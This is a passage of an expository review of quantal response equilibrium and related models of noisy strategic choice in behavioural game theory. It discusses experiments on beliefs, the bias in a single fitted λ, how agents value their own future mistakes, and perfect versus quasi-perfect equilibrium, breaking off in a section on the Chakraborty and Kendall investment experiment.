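| | Left | Right | Right (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 50, 10 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
| Down | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |
| Down (copy) | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |

Row players chose Up 78% of the time and Column players chose Left 71% of the time. The best-fitting QRE predicts 51% and 33%, while the cognitive hierarchy model comes closer with 73% and 50%. In the cognitive hierarchy, level-1 players assume their opponents play randomly. Against random play, Row's expected payoff is 23.3 from Up and 16.7 from Down, so Row players at level 1 and above choose Up. A random Row player chooses one of the two Downs two-thirds of the time, so level-1 Column players choose Left. Level-2 Column players expect many Row players to choose Up, so they choose Right.

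The duplicate problem explains part of QRE's failure here, but QRE would still fail if the copies were treated as one move. Given what the Row players did, a Column player's expected payoff was 12.2 from Left and 17.8 from Right. QRE assumes that players know this, so it predicts that they choose Right more often than Left, however noisy they are. Most of the 37 Column players chose Left, as they would if they expected Row players to choose Up less than half the time. Mistaken beliefs are the natural explanation, though Up and Left were also the only moves without a copy and may have stood out for that reason.

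Another game gives the opposite result. Both players choose from A, B and C, and each entry is the row player's payoff.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 |
| B | 91 | 27 | 51 |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 |

B is the best response to random play, A is the best response to B, and B is the best response to A. Reasoning in steps therefore alternates between A and B and generally skips C. But both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium, and 63% of the subjects chose C, close to the 64% that QRE predicts. The cognitive hierarchy fits no better than random choice in this game, whatever the average number of steps, and truncated QRE also fits worse than plain QRE (scores of 78.3 and 73.2). So players who seem to underestimate their opponents in one game can behave as if they predict them well in another.

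### A bet that nobody should accept

The betting game tests beliefs about rationality several layers deep. One of four states, A to D, holds with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it is one of A and B or one of C and D. Player 2 learns whether it is A, is D, or is one of B and C. If both players bet, they split 70 points as follows:

| State | Points to Player 1 | Points to Player 2 |
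|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either player declines, each expects 36 points. Player 2 should decline in state A, where betting yields only 3. If Player 1 learns that the state is A or B, a bet is therefore possible only in B, where it yields 7, so Player 1 should decline too. If Player 2 knows this and learns that the state is B or C, a bet is possible only in C, where it yields 15, so Player 2 should decline. Player 1 can then bet only in D, where betting yields 19, and should decline there as well. Each step assumes a little more about what the other player understands, and together they rule out any bet.

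In fact, Player 2 bet about 45% of the time on learning that the state was B or C. That mistake cost less than a cent on average, so by itself it is weak evidence about beliefs. Stronger evidence is that the same people rarely erred when the right choice did not depend on the opponent. Player 2 bet only 5.5% of the time in A and 96.7% of the time in D. QRE has a single λ for everyone, and a value low enough to fit the rest of the betting makes its predictions for these easy choices too noisy, at 12.9% and 78.7%. Truncated QRE predicts 4.8% and 95.2%, because it allows people to be reliable themselves while expecting others to be unreliable. Its score is 1024, against 1052 for QRE and 1074 for the cognitive hierarchy. For heterogeneous QRE, the best-fitting spread of λ was zero, so allowing for differences between people did not improve the fit when the model assumed that everyone had correct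 beliefs about those differences.

Rogers and colleagues also found that betting died out only slowly over the 25 rounds, so these players did not quickly learn from experience what to expect.

### One λ for a mixed population

Analysts often pool everyone's choices and fit one λ even when they do not believe people are alike. The fitted value depends heavily on which choices the experimenter offered, though it can look like an average. In one example, half the population has λ = 0, half has λ = 4, and everyone chooses between two options.

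| Payoff gap | Better option chosen by those with λ = 4 | Better option chosen by everyone | λ fitted to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 55% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | above 99.9% | 75% | 0.37 |

Each person's λ is the same in every row, and none is near any of the fitted values. The overall success rate cannot exceed 75%, because half the people are guessing. For a single logit player's success rate to stay at 75% as the gap grows, λ would have to keep falling. An analyst who estimated a λ of 1.98 from the smallest gap would expect 99.7% correct choices at the largest one.

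Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that the error always goes in the same direction when there are two options with different payoffs. With m people whose parameters are λ₁ to λₘ and a payoff gap of Δ, the fitted value is

$$\lambda_{\text{fit}}=\frac{1}{\Delta}\,q^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\mu=1}^{m}q(\lambda_\mu\Delta)\right)$$

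where q turns a scaled payoff gap into the probability of choosing the better option. This value is always below the average of the individual parameters unless everyone is identical. Starting from λ = 2 and a gap of 1, lowering one person's λ to 0 costs 38 percentage points of accuracy, while raising another's to 4 gains only 10. The least rational people therefore have the largest effect on the fitted number. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the fitted λ approaches the average, and as the gap grows, it approaches the λ of the least rational person in the population.

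Golman applied this to a game that 214 people played for Guyer and Rapoport in 1972. One move always paid 1 more than the other, and 90% of the subjects chose it, which gives a fitted λ of 2.2. If the subjects consisted of two equal groups, the less rational group could have a λ anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.2, and the other group's λ could be arbitrarily high. Suppose the two values are 1.39 and 461, which fit the data perfectly. If all the payoffs are then divided by 100, the more rational group still chooses the better move 99% of the time, while the other group is close to guessing. The population as a whole chooses it 75% of the time, whereas the original estimate of 2.2 would have predicted 50.5%. The fitted λ is now about 108.

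These examples are extreme by design. In more than 8,000 simulated games, most with more moves to choose from, Golman found that the fitted λ was below the average λ in 93% of cases and was 85% of the average overall. Rogers and colleagues' estimates show a bias of about this size. They estimated λ at 0.10 when they fitted one value to all the matrix games, and at an average of 0.12 when they allowed it to vary.

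Averaging over a mixed population also weakens Goeree and colleagues' reply to the charge that QRE can fit anything, because that reply relied on independent and identically distributed disturbances. Golman (2011) shows in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* that a single representative player can stand in for the whole population, but except in rare cases that player's disturbances cannot be independent and identically distributed, even if every individual's are. The weaker conditions of regular QRE hold up better under averaging. If each person chooses better options more often than worse ones, so does the group, and Friedman and Ward rely on this when they test those conditions on pooled data. Smaller payoffs should still mean more errors, for example, though the exact number does not carry over from one game to another.

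### When λ changes with the game and the stakes

Differences between people do not account for all of the instability in λ. Fitted one game at a time, Rogers and colleagues' estimates for QRE range from 0.03 to 0.98, except in two games where the best-fitting value is infinite. If a fixed spread of λ in the population explained this variation, heterogeneous QRE should fit about as well with one distribution for all games as with a separate one for each. But refitting the distribution to each game improves the model's score from 1183 to 1132, nearly as large a gain as for ordinary QRE. The uniform distribution may be the wrong shape, but it seems more likely that something about the games changes how noisily people play.

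Logit QRE with a fixed λ has a similar problem when the stakes change. It predicts that scaling up all the payoffs should make players much more reliable, but Friedman and Ward note that experiments often contradict this, citing the one by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. Gressani (2015), in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, lets players choose their own λ by weighing the costs and benefits of precision while estimating their rival's. But a player who becomes more careful when more is at stake would respond even more to the size of the payoffs than ordinary logit predicts.

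Noise in beliefs is a better explanation. In the game with a prize of 9, Row should choose Up whenever the probability of Left is above 10%. If Row always picks the better move given a momentary belief about the probability of Left, and that belief is above 10% nine times out of ten, Row chooses Up 90% of the time. This holds whether the payoffs are in cents or dollars, because scaling up all the payoffs does not move the 10% threshold. An analyst who attributed the errors to logit choice and measured all payoffs in cents would find that λ fell a hundredfold when the experimenter switched to dollars.

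Friedman and Ward use a hypothetical pair of games to show that the same confusion can spoil predictions from one game to another even when the stakes are equal. In the matching pennies game, Up is worth 20 more than Down on average given how Column plays, but Row chooses it only 60% of the time. In the other game, each of Row's moves pays its average from the first game for certain, and Row takes the better move 95% of the time. Fitting a logit curve to the second game gives a λ about seven times as large. Row may be equally careful in both games but less sure what Column will do in the first. A λ estimated from play against an opponent can therefore reflect uncertainty about the opponent, and using it to predict a choice that involves no opponent will then overestimate errors.

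### Asking players what they expect

Experimenters can try to separate the two kinds of noise by asking players for their beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) did this in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, using 14 games in which each player had three moves. Subjects' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves. According to an earlier version of the paper, subjects seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing, and failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

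This changes how to read Weizsäcker's earlier result. If people know more about their opponents than they use when they play, they can seem to underestimate their opponents' rationality more than they do. Telling them how rational their opponents are might not help, so the remedy would also be different.

The size of the mismatch varies. In Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, which used ten games of the same size, 67% of moves were best responses to stated beliefs and 70% agreed with Nash equilibrium. In the games where one player's gain was the other's loss, agreement with equilibrium rose to 78%, and equilibrium predicted moves better than simple models of step-by-step reasoning did.

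Stated beliefs also call for caution. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking for beliefs changed how people played a repeated matching pennies game, but only for the player whose possible payoffs were very unequal. Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that the wording of the question also matters. People thinking about what everyone else was doing assumed that others were like themselves, much as in the self-centred version of QRE, while people thinking about their own opponent adjusted their stated belief to fit the move they had made. That adjustment would make players look more consistent than they are, and Bauer and Wolff doubt that any way of asking is free of bias.

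Friedman and Ward designed their experiment with some of these problems in mind. They used six versions of matching pennies in which Row's prize for one outcome was 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1, and every other winning payoff was 20. Students at Columbia and Barnard first played each version twice. In a second stage, 110 of them played each version five more times. Before each choice, they stated how likely a randomly chosen first-stage opponent was to make a particular move. They received no feedback and the first-stage moves were already fixed, so they had nothing new to learn between reports.

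A typical subject's five answers about the same game still spanned 21 to 25 percentage points. This variation predicted what people did, so it was not just careless reporting. When a Column player's stated belief changed by one percentage point, the probability of the corresponding move changed by 0.4 to 1 point. This was true even when beliefs were so extreme that a small change could not affect which move was better.

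To compare the two sources of noise, Friedman and Ward calculated what each subject would have done with only one of them. In one calculation, the subject always held their median belief but responded to it noisily. In the other, the subject's belief varied as reported, but they always chose the better move. For Row players, both calculations differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. For Column players, the average error was 13 points with only noisy responses and 16 with only noisy beliefs, and most of that difference came from four people who almost always chose the worse move. Predicting random play would have given errors of 36 points for Row players and 41 for Column players.

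The results support QRE's account of choices better than its account of beliefs. Given their stated beliefs, Column players chose the better move more often than the worse one, and they chose a move more often when they expected it to pay more. Their beliefs also shifted in the right direction as Row's prize changed. But beliefs were not centred on what opponents actually did, and they differed even more between people than within one person. QRE rules out both. The subjects' moves were statistically indistinguishable from those in earlier experiments on similar games where people received feedback, which weakens the objection that QRE assumes experienced players and these subjects received no feedback. The reports from Row players are less reliable, because asking for beliefs changed their moves here too.

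A fixed λ may not describe how noisily players respond even to their own beliefs. Wolff and Folli (2024) made some subjects more uncertain about what to believe, and those subjects more often made choices that contradicted their stated beliefs. The effect remained after Wolff and Folli controlled for how much each error cost. Logit choice depends only on expected payoffs, so it does not account for how confident a player is in the probabilities used to calculate them.

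Goeree and Louis (2017), in *M Equilibrium*, conclude that QRE should drop the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. They find it odd to assume that players who make mistakes can solve equations that an analyst can only solve numerically, and that players with different values of λ hold identical beliefs. The first objection has less force if players learn what to expect from experience. The paper's experiment used five variations of matching pennies. Nash equilibrium, QRE and step-by-step models each make the same prediction for all five, but subjects' choices and beliefs differed substantially between them. Beliefs did not match choices in any of the games.

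Their alternative, M equilibrium, has no λ. Players must choose an option more often the higher the payoff they expect from it, and their beliefs must rank the options in the same order as the opponents' actual behaviour would. Beliefs can otherwise be wrong and can differ between people. The theory gives a range of possible behaviour instead of one set of probabilities, but the range shrinks quickly as the number of players or moves grows.

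Even M equilibrium is too strict for some data. In Rogers and colleagues' matching pennies game with duplicate moves, Right was the better move for Column players given what Row players actually did. M equilibrium therefore requires Column players to choose Left less often than Right, but they chose Left 71% of the time. They apparently ranked their options in the wrong order, which truncated QRE allows.

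## Three ways a noisy agent can value its own later choices

A player who moves more than once has to predict its own behaviour as well as its opponents'. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended QRE to games with several moves by splitting each player into agents, one for each point at which the player may move. A player's agents all share that player's payoff, but each makes its own noisy choice and none controls the others. An agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) is a QRE of the game among all the players' agents. A player in AQRE therefore treats its own later moves as it treats an opponent's, as events with known probabilities.

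If players can see all earlier moves, an analyst can find the AQRE by working backwards. The last player to move faces known payoffs, so logit choice gives the probabilities directly. Those probabilities determine the average payoff from each option at the move before, logit choice gives the probabilities there, and so on back to the start. At any point h where player i moves, the condition is

$$P(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{\lambda V_i(h,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda V_i(h,b)}}$$

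where V_i(h, a) is i's average final payoff after move a, given that everyone, including i, will choose noisily from then on.

Every move has some chance of happening, so play can reach every point in the game, and players can use Bayes' rule to form beliefs at each one. In standard theory, players may need beliefs about situations that should never arise, where Bayes' rule does not apply. Goeree and colleagues explain that AQRE needs no extra assumptions about such beliefs, and that it approaches a sequential equilibrium as λ grows. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one from every point onwards. Logit AQRE selects just one sequential equilibrium in almost every game. McKelvey and Palfrey found that this selection predicted patterns of behaviour in signalling experiments, where one player's move can reveal private information, even when it conflicted with more standard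 ways of choosing between equilibria.

### Three values for the same menu

Suppose the later menu contains options worth 10 and 8. With λ = 1, the agent will take the better one 88% of the time. There are at least three ways to value this menu in advance:

$$V_{\text{ignore}}=\max_i u_i\qquad V_{\text{mistakes}}=\sum_i P(i)\,u_i\qquad V_{\text{taste}}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_i e^{\lambda u_i}$$

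An agent that ignores its noise expects to take the best option, so it values the menu at 10. An agent that treats its noise as mistakes averages the utilities, weighted by its probability of choosing each option, and gets 9.76. An agent that treats its noise as taste shocks expects the option worth 8 on average to be the better one occasionally, and expects to choose it exactly when it is. The third formula gives the average value of whichever option turns out better, assuming the shocks follow a double exponential distribution with mean zero. This is 10.13, more than either option is worth alone, because two options give two chances of a favourable shock.

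Now offer each agent a sure 9.9 in place of the menu. The first choice is noisy too, with the same λ.

| How the agent treats its later noise | Value of the menu | Chance of choosing the menu over 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10 | 52% |
| Counts it as mistakes | 9.76 | 47% |
| Counts it as taste shocks | 10.13 | 56% |

Only the agent that counts its noise as mistakes prefers to bind itself by taking the 9.9. It gives up an option worth 10 to avoid the risk of choosing the 8.

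Which agent is right depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise is mistakes, the agent that ignores it loses 0.14 on average whenever it goes on to the menu. If the noise is taste shocks, an agent that takes the 9.9 gives up 0.23. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki treat the noise as taste shocks in their dynamic model, where behaviour looks random only to the analyst.

AQRE treats noise as mistakes. This is slightly awkward because QRE can also be derived from random disturbances to payoffs. If those disturbances are real, a later agent benefits from responding to them, but the earlier agents in AQRE ignore that benefit.

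### Splitting one choice into two

The order of decisions also affects the three valuations differently. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses among A, worth 10, and B and C, each worth 9. It could choose among all three at once. It could decide first whether to take A, and choose between B and C only if it does not. Or it could decide first whether to take C, and choose between A and B only if it does not. The table shows the probability that it ends up with A.

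| Arrangement | Ignores noise | Mistakes | Taste shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| A first, then B or C | 73% | 73% | 58% |
| C first, then A or B | 53% | 49% | 58% |

The taste-shock agent is unaffected because its value for a menu already includes a bonus for the number of options in it. For the other two agents, putting B and C behind a single first-stage option leaves fewer wrong options to choose from at that stage, while putting A behind a second decision adds another chance to miss it.

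Many game theorists hold that such rearrangements should not matter, since the players have the same strategies and payoffs in each version. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that AQRE systematically violates this invariance principle, and that its predictions match some results from an experiment by Schotter and colleagues (1994), in which people played games that differed only in arrangement. This is some evidence for treating later choices as separate noisy decisions. It does not by itself show that people foresee their mistakes, because an agent that ignores its future mistakes is also sensitive to the arrangement.

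### Telling mistakes from taste shocks

All three agents take the 10 over the 8 with the same probability, so their choices from that menu don't reveal how they regard their noise. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) showed how a choice between menus can reveal this. In Ke's model, a decision maker first chooses a menu and then a lottery from it, with noise at both stages.

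Ke's central axiom is called rational expectation of mistakes. Each menu has a corresponding lottery, which yields each outcome with the same probability as the decision maker's choice from the menu would. For the menu of 10 and 8 at λ = 1, this lottery pays 10 with probability 88% and 8 with probability 12%. The axiom requires the decision maker to choose among menus with the same probabilities as among the corresponding lotteries. Someone who understands their own error rate and cares only about outcomes has no reason to treat a menu and its lottery differently.

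With five more standard axioms, this implies that the decision maker behaves as if

$$U(\text{menu})=\sum_i P(i)\,U(i),\qquad P(i)=\frac{\varphi(U(i))}{\sum_j\varphi(U(j))}$$

The first equation is the probability-weighted average that AQRE uses. In the second, φ is any suitable increasing function that converts utility into a propensity to choose, and the decision maker uses the same φ to choose between menus. Logit choice is the case where φ(u) = e^{λu}. Conversely, anyone whose choices follow these equations satisfies the axioms, so an experimenter could in principle test the model using only data on choices.

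In the earlier example, an agent that counts its noise as mistakes chooses both the menu and the matching lottery over a sure 9.9 about 47% of the time. The other two agents choose the lottery equally often, but an agent that ignores its noise chooses the menu 52% of the time and a taste-shock agent chooses it 56% of the time. Comparing the menu with a sure 10 would help separate these two, because the agent that ignores its noise is indifferent and the taste-shock agent prefers the menu. These differences are small, so it would take a couple of hundred choices to distinguish even the 47% from the 56% reliably. The test also assumes that people do not care whether they or a random device makes the final selection. Someone who enjoys being in control would favour the menu and look like a taste-shock agent.

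Ke's framework also lets researchers test the logit formula separately from self-prediction. Under logit choice, adding the same amount to the expected utility of both options leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Ke tested this on about 50 doctoral students at the University of Michigan in each of two years. They first chose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. They then chose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair replaces an 89% chance of nothing in both options of the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million. In both years, fewer students chose the riskier option in the second pair. Ke suggests that people's tendency to err may depend on how good all the options are, which a different φ can represent. The traditional explanation is that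 people give extra weight to certainty, which would mean the problem is with expected utility rather than the noise.

### When a worse option makes a menu better

If noise counts as mistakes, a menu can become more valuable when its worse option gets even worse. At λ = 1, a menu of options worth 10 and 9 has a value of 9.73. Lowering the second option from 9 to 7 raises the menu's value to 9.86. The agent mistakenly chooses the second option 27% of the time when it is worth 9, losing 1 each time, but only 5% of the time when it is worth 7, losing 3. The average loss falls because each mistake loses three times as much but is less than a fifth as likely.

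Ke gives an example in which both options improve and the menu still gets worse. A menu containing an option worth 2 and an extremely bad one is worth almost 2, because the agent almost never takes the bad one. A menu containing options worth 2.1 and 1 is worth about 1.83.

This is not a peculiarity of logit choice. Ke proves that no way of valuing menus can have all three of the following properties when utilities can take any value:

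- Monotonicity: improving one option without worsening the other makes a two-option menu better.
- Betweenness: a two-option menu is worth no more than its better option and no less than its worse one.
- Reducibility: as one option becomes extremely bad, the menu's value approaches that of the other option.

The proof starts with two options that are both worth u. By betweenness, the menu is also worth u. As one option gets steadily worse, monotonicity implies that the menu's value drops below u and keeps falling, but reducibility implies that it approaches u, and it can't do both.

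Each of the three valuations lacks one of these properties. The mistakes valuation under logit choice lacks monotonicity. The taste-shock valuation lacks betweenness, since it gives the menu of 10 and 8 a value of 10.13. Taking the maximum lacks monotonicity in a milder way, because improving the worse option may not change the menu's value. An agent that expected to choose uniformly at random would satisfy monotonicity and betweenness but not reducibility, since one awful option would make the whole menu awful.

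### How much foreseen mistakes can cost

Because large mistakes are rare and small ones are cheap, there is a limit to how much an agent can expect to lose through mistakes in a single choice. If two options differ by d, the average loss compared with always choosing the better one is

$$L=\frac{d}{1+e^{\lambda d}}$$

At λ = 1 this gives:

| Difference between the options | Chance of a mistake | Average loss |
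|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum loss of about 0.28/λ, at λd ≈ 1.28. So an agent that foresees its mistakes in one later choice between two options will give up at most about 0.28/λ to avoid making that choice.

Logit multiplies this loss by λ in the agent's earlier choice, so foreseeing the mistakes changes the log-odds of that choice by at most 0.28, whatever λ is, and its probability by at most 7 percentage points. It would therefore be hard to tell from an experiment with one later choice between two options whether people who follow logit choice foresee their mistakes, unless they choose much more carefully at the first stage than at the second.

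The limit on expected loss rises slowly as options are added. The worst case is a menu with one best option and many others that are somewhat worse and equal in value to each other. The expected loss can then reach 1.10/λ with ten options and 2.63/λ with a hundred.

More steps can matter far more. Ten separate choices between two options can cost up to 2.8/λ altogether, and the effect on behaviour is stronger if each step depends on the ones after it. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the agent can carry on or stop. Stopping at any step pays 8, while completing the task pays 10. With λ = 1, the three agents behave very differently:

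| How the agent treats its later noise | Value of starting the task | Chance of carrying on at the first step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10 | 88% | 28% |
| Counts it as mistakes | 8.04 | 52% | 2% |
| Counts it as taste shocks | 10.86 | 94% | 42% |

At the last step, all three agents carry on 88% of the time. The agent that foresees mistakes knows this, so it values reaching the last step at only 9.76. That makes carrying on at the ninth step less valuable, so it stops there more often, which makes carrying on at the eighth step less valuable, and so on. By the first step, it expects so little from carrying on that it chooses almost at random.

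If the noise consists of mistakes, accurate self-prediction lowers this agent's average payoff. It gets 8.04, compared with 8.56 for the agent that ignores its noise, which overestimates the value of carrying on and so is more likely to do it. Foresight helps when the agent can avoid the task. If both agents can take a sure 9 instead of starting, the one that foresees its mistakes does so 72% of the time and averages 8.73, compared with 27% and 8.68 for the other.

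### Aversion to large menus

The agents so far differ in how they value later outcomes, but people may also find choosing itself unpleasant or tiring. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, start from the taste-shock value and subtract a penalty that depends on the number of options n:

$$V=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\sum_i e^{\lambda u_i}-c\,\ln n\right)$$

The number c measures choice aversion. (They write κ for it and set λ to 1.) Choice aversion doesn't affect which option the agent takes from a given menu. When c = 0, the formula gives the taste-shock value, and the agent always welcomes another option, however bad. Applied economists usually assume c = 0 when they model decisions over time.

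Fudenberg and Strzalecki call an agent with c = 1 error-averse. With λ = 1, it values the menu of 10 and 8 at 9.43, which is 0.33 less than the 9.76 that comes from counting noise as mistakes. The difference is the penalty on precision described earlier, so the agent counts both the mistakes it will make and the effort of avoiding others. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that this effort model and the model of taste shocks with a size penalty predict exactly the same choices at every stage, so even an agent's choices between menus can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

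An agent with one option benefits from a second only if it would choose the second with probability above 1 − 2^(−c). At c = 1, the new option must be better than the old one. In the example, the agent would choose the 8 over the 10 only 12% of the time, so any agent with c above 0.18 would rather not have the 8 available.

This model differs from Ke's in how it values menus with very bad options. If a menu has one option worth 10 and one worth −100, a logit agent that counts only its mistakes values the menu at almost exactly 10, because it will hardly ever choose wrongly. The error-averse agent values it at 9.31, or at 8.61 if there are three options worth −100. Fudenberg and Strzalecki remark that they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great choice to the same menu with several awful choices added, because choosing takes time and effort and they sometimes make mistakes. A model that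 counts only mistakes can explain this preference if the awful options are hard to recognise, but not if they are obviously awful.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki apply their model to a magazine subscription. Buying single issues lets the reader skip the dull ones, but requires a decision every time. Leaving price aside, a reader who would skip a quarter of the issues is more likely than not to subscribe if c is above 0.42. For a reader who would skip half, the threshold is 1. Readers who bind themselves by subscribing do so to avoid having to decide, and need not expect to decide badly.

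Choice aversion also affects when people want to decide. Suppose someone will receive one of several rewards on a fixed date and can choose it now or later. In the model, an impatient agent wants to choose as early as possible if c = 0, because choosing is then a pleasure, and wants to wait if c is 1 or more, because choosing is then a burden. Timing matters because taste shocks attach to the act of choosing, even if its consequences come much later. Fudenberg and Strzalecki acknowledge that this follows from where they put the shocks. If shocks affected only consumption, agents would never prefer a smaller menu or an earlier decision. They knew of no data on how common each combination of preferences is.

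All these agents know the probabilities of their later choices. *Boundedly rational backward induction* (Ke, 2019) models an agent that does not. It predicts its choices perfectly for a fixed number of stages, and beyond that it can value a menu as if it were going to choose uniformly at random. Suppose it can predict one stage ahead and will face a choice between a sure 2 and a later menu of 0, 1.5 and 3. One stage before that choice, it values the menu at its average of 1.5 and plans to take the 2. When it reaches the choice, it can predict that it will take the 3 from the menu, so it chooses the menu instead. This agent makes no random errors, but it avoids distant menus that contain bad options because it underestimates its own later rationality.

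### Whose slips should a player allow for?

Game theorists had already argued about self-prediction for games where errors are vanishingly rare. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed that a sensible equilibrium should survive a tiny chance of error at every move, which theorists call a tremble. *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games* (Hillas, 1996) defines this using a sequence of noisy strategies that give every move some probability and approach the proposed equilibrium. The equilibrium is perfect if each planned move is also the best one when behaviour at every other point, including the player's own later moves, follows the noisy strategies. In the quasi-perfect equilibrium that Eric van Damme proposed in 1984, only the other players' moves follow the noisy strategies, and players assume that they will carry out their own plans without error.

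Hillas explains the difference between perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium by what the noise represents. Perfect equilibrium fits the idea that everyone, including the player making the plan, really does make mistakes. Quasi-perfect equilibrium fits the idea that players are slightly unsure what others will do, which gives them no reason to doubt their own plans.

The main argument for van Damme's version comes from Jean-François Mertens, who saw a problem in Selten's version that a simple game illustrates. Player 1 can choose between two outcomes herself or let Player 2 choose. One outcome gives both players 1, and the other gives both 0. Handing over the choice can be part of a perfect equilibrium if Player 1 thinks she is more likely to slip than Player 2. But keeping the choice and picking 1 weakly dominates handing it over, since it does at least as well whatever Player 2 plans and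 better if Player 2 would pick 0. Game theorists generally regard playing a dominated strategy as irrational. Quasi-perfect equilibrium rules out such strategies because Player 1 ignores her own possible slips.

*Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) went further with a game in which each player has a dominant strategy but no perfect equilibrium has both players using it. The two players vote on which of them will perform an effortless task. Both get 1 if it is done correctly and 0 otherwise. If both vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for himself, chance decides. If each votes for the other, an outsider who cannot fail does it. Voting for yourself and then doing the task correctly is the dominant strategy. But players who are equally likely to slip do best by voting for each other, because that gives the task to the outsider. Mertens concluded that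 the "quasi" concept seemed "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

This argument depends on whether a player can choose an entire plan. Keeping the choice and picking 1 dominates handing it over only if Player 1 can be sure she will pick 1. If her later move is a separate noisy event, she can't really choose that strategy, or the dominant strategy in the voting game. It then makes sense to call in the outsider.

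Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, argue against van Damme's version with a one-player game. The player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or go on to a choice between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfect equilibrium permits her to go on, since she is certain that she will pick the 1. Blume and Meier ask why anyone would risk a later mistake when the best payoff is available now. Perfect equilibrium, by contrast, requires her to take the 1 immediately.

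Players in AQRE allow for their own errors, as they do in Selten's theory, but the two theories give different answers in this game. Under AQRE, the player takes the immediate payoff 57% of the time at λ = 1 and 50.01% of the time at λ = 10. As λ increases, her later mistake becomes rare much faster than she becomes sensitive to small differences in value, so the probability that she takes the immediate payoff approaches 50%.

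Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which players allow for their own slips but consider them infinitely less likely than slips by others. Player 1 then keeps the choice in the two-player game, and the single player takes the immediate 1, which Blume and Meier consider the correct answers. But the compromise requires each player to believe that they are far more reliable than the other, and in a two-player game at least one of them must be wrong.

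Blume and Meier note that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs, so the disagreement about vanishing errors matters only in games with exact ties, like these. Errors of ordinary size can matter even without a tie. For example, if Player 1's λ is 1 and Player 2's is 3, Player 1 would pick the wrong outcome 27% of the time and Player 2 only 5% of the time, so Player 1 should be willing to give up as much as 0.22 in payoff to have Player 2 choose.

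## Experiments on whether people foresee their own choices

Most experiments on games with several moves cannot isolate how people predict their own choices, because the players also have to predict each other. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) removed the other players by having each subject make an investment and later decide what to do with it, so subjects had only their own choices to predict. The study has since appeared in the Journal of the European Economic Association, according to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026).

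### An investment with a way out

Each subject starts with one dollar and can withdraw any part of it immediately at a known return. The rest stays in a project that randomly offers a high or a low return. After seeing the offered return, the subject accepts it or takes an outside option. The outside option is worse than the high return and at least as good as the low one, so the subject should accept the high return and refuse the low one.

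In one version, withdrawing immediately pays 1.5 per dollar, the outside option pays 1, and the project offers 2.2 or 0 with equal probability. Someone who will refuse the 0 faces a gamble in which each invested dollar pays 2.2 or 1, for an average of 1.6. Raising the low return from 0 to 0.7 should not affect how much this person invests, because they would refuse 0.7 too.

Chakraborty and Kendall used five groups of problems, with an outside option of 1 in all of them:

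| Group | Return on immediate withdrawal | High return | Chance of high return | Average return on investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 30% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 30% | 1.6 |

Each group contains four versions, with a low return of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, which makes twenty versions in all. Afterwards the subjects completed five lotteries, one for each group, to measure how much each subject disliked risk. The lotteries involved no later decision, and each paid what the investment would pay someone who always chose correctly at the second stage.

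The experiment ran online with 249 people from the United States. Chakraborty and Kendall removed 35 who took the smaller of two amounts of money more than twice at the second stage, reasoning that they were probably not paying attention. In a longer version of the task with a separate group of 251 people, the same rule removed 25, or 10%. The rule is a reasonable way to deal with inattention, but it also removes the people who had the best reason to be cautious. With few later errors left in the data, the two-stage experiment could much more easily show people expecting too many errors than too few.

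### How the unused return affected investment

Subjects invested less overall in the twenty problems than in the matching lotteries. Part of the difference may come from how the tasks were presented, because people invested more than in the lottery when the low return was 1, the same as the outside option. Chakraborty and Kendall therefore relied mainly on comparisons within each group, where only the low return changes. In all five groups, average investment was lower at each of the three low returns below 1 than at 1, and every difference was statistically significant.

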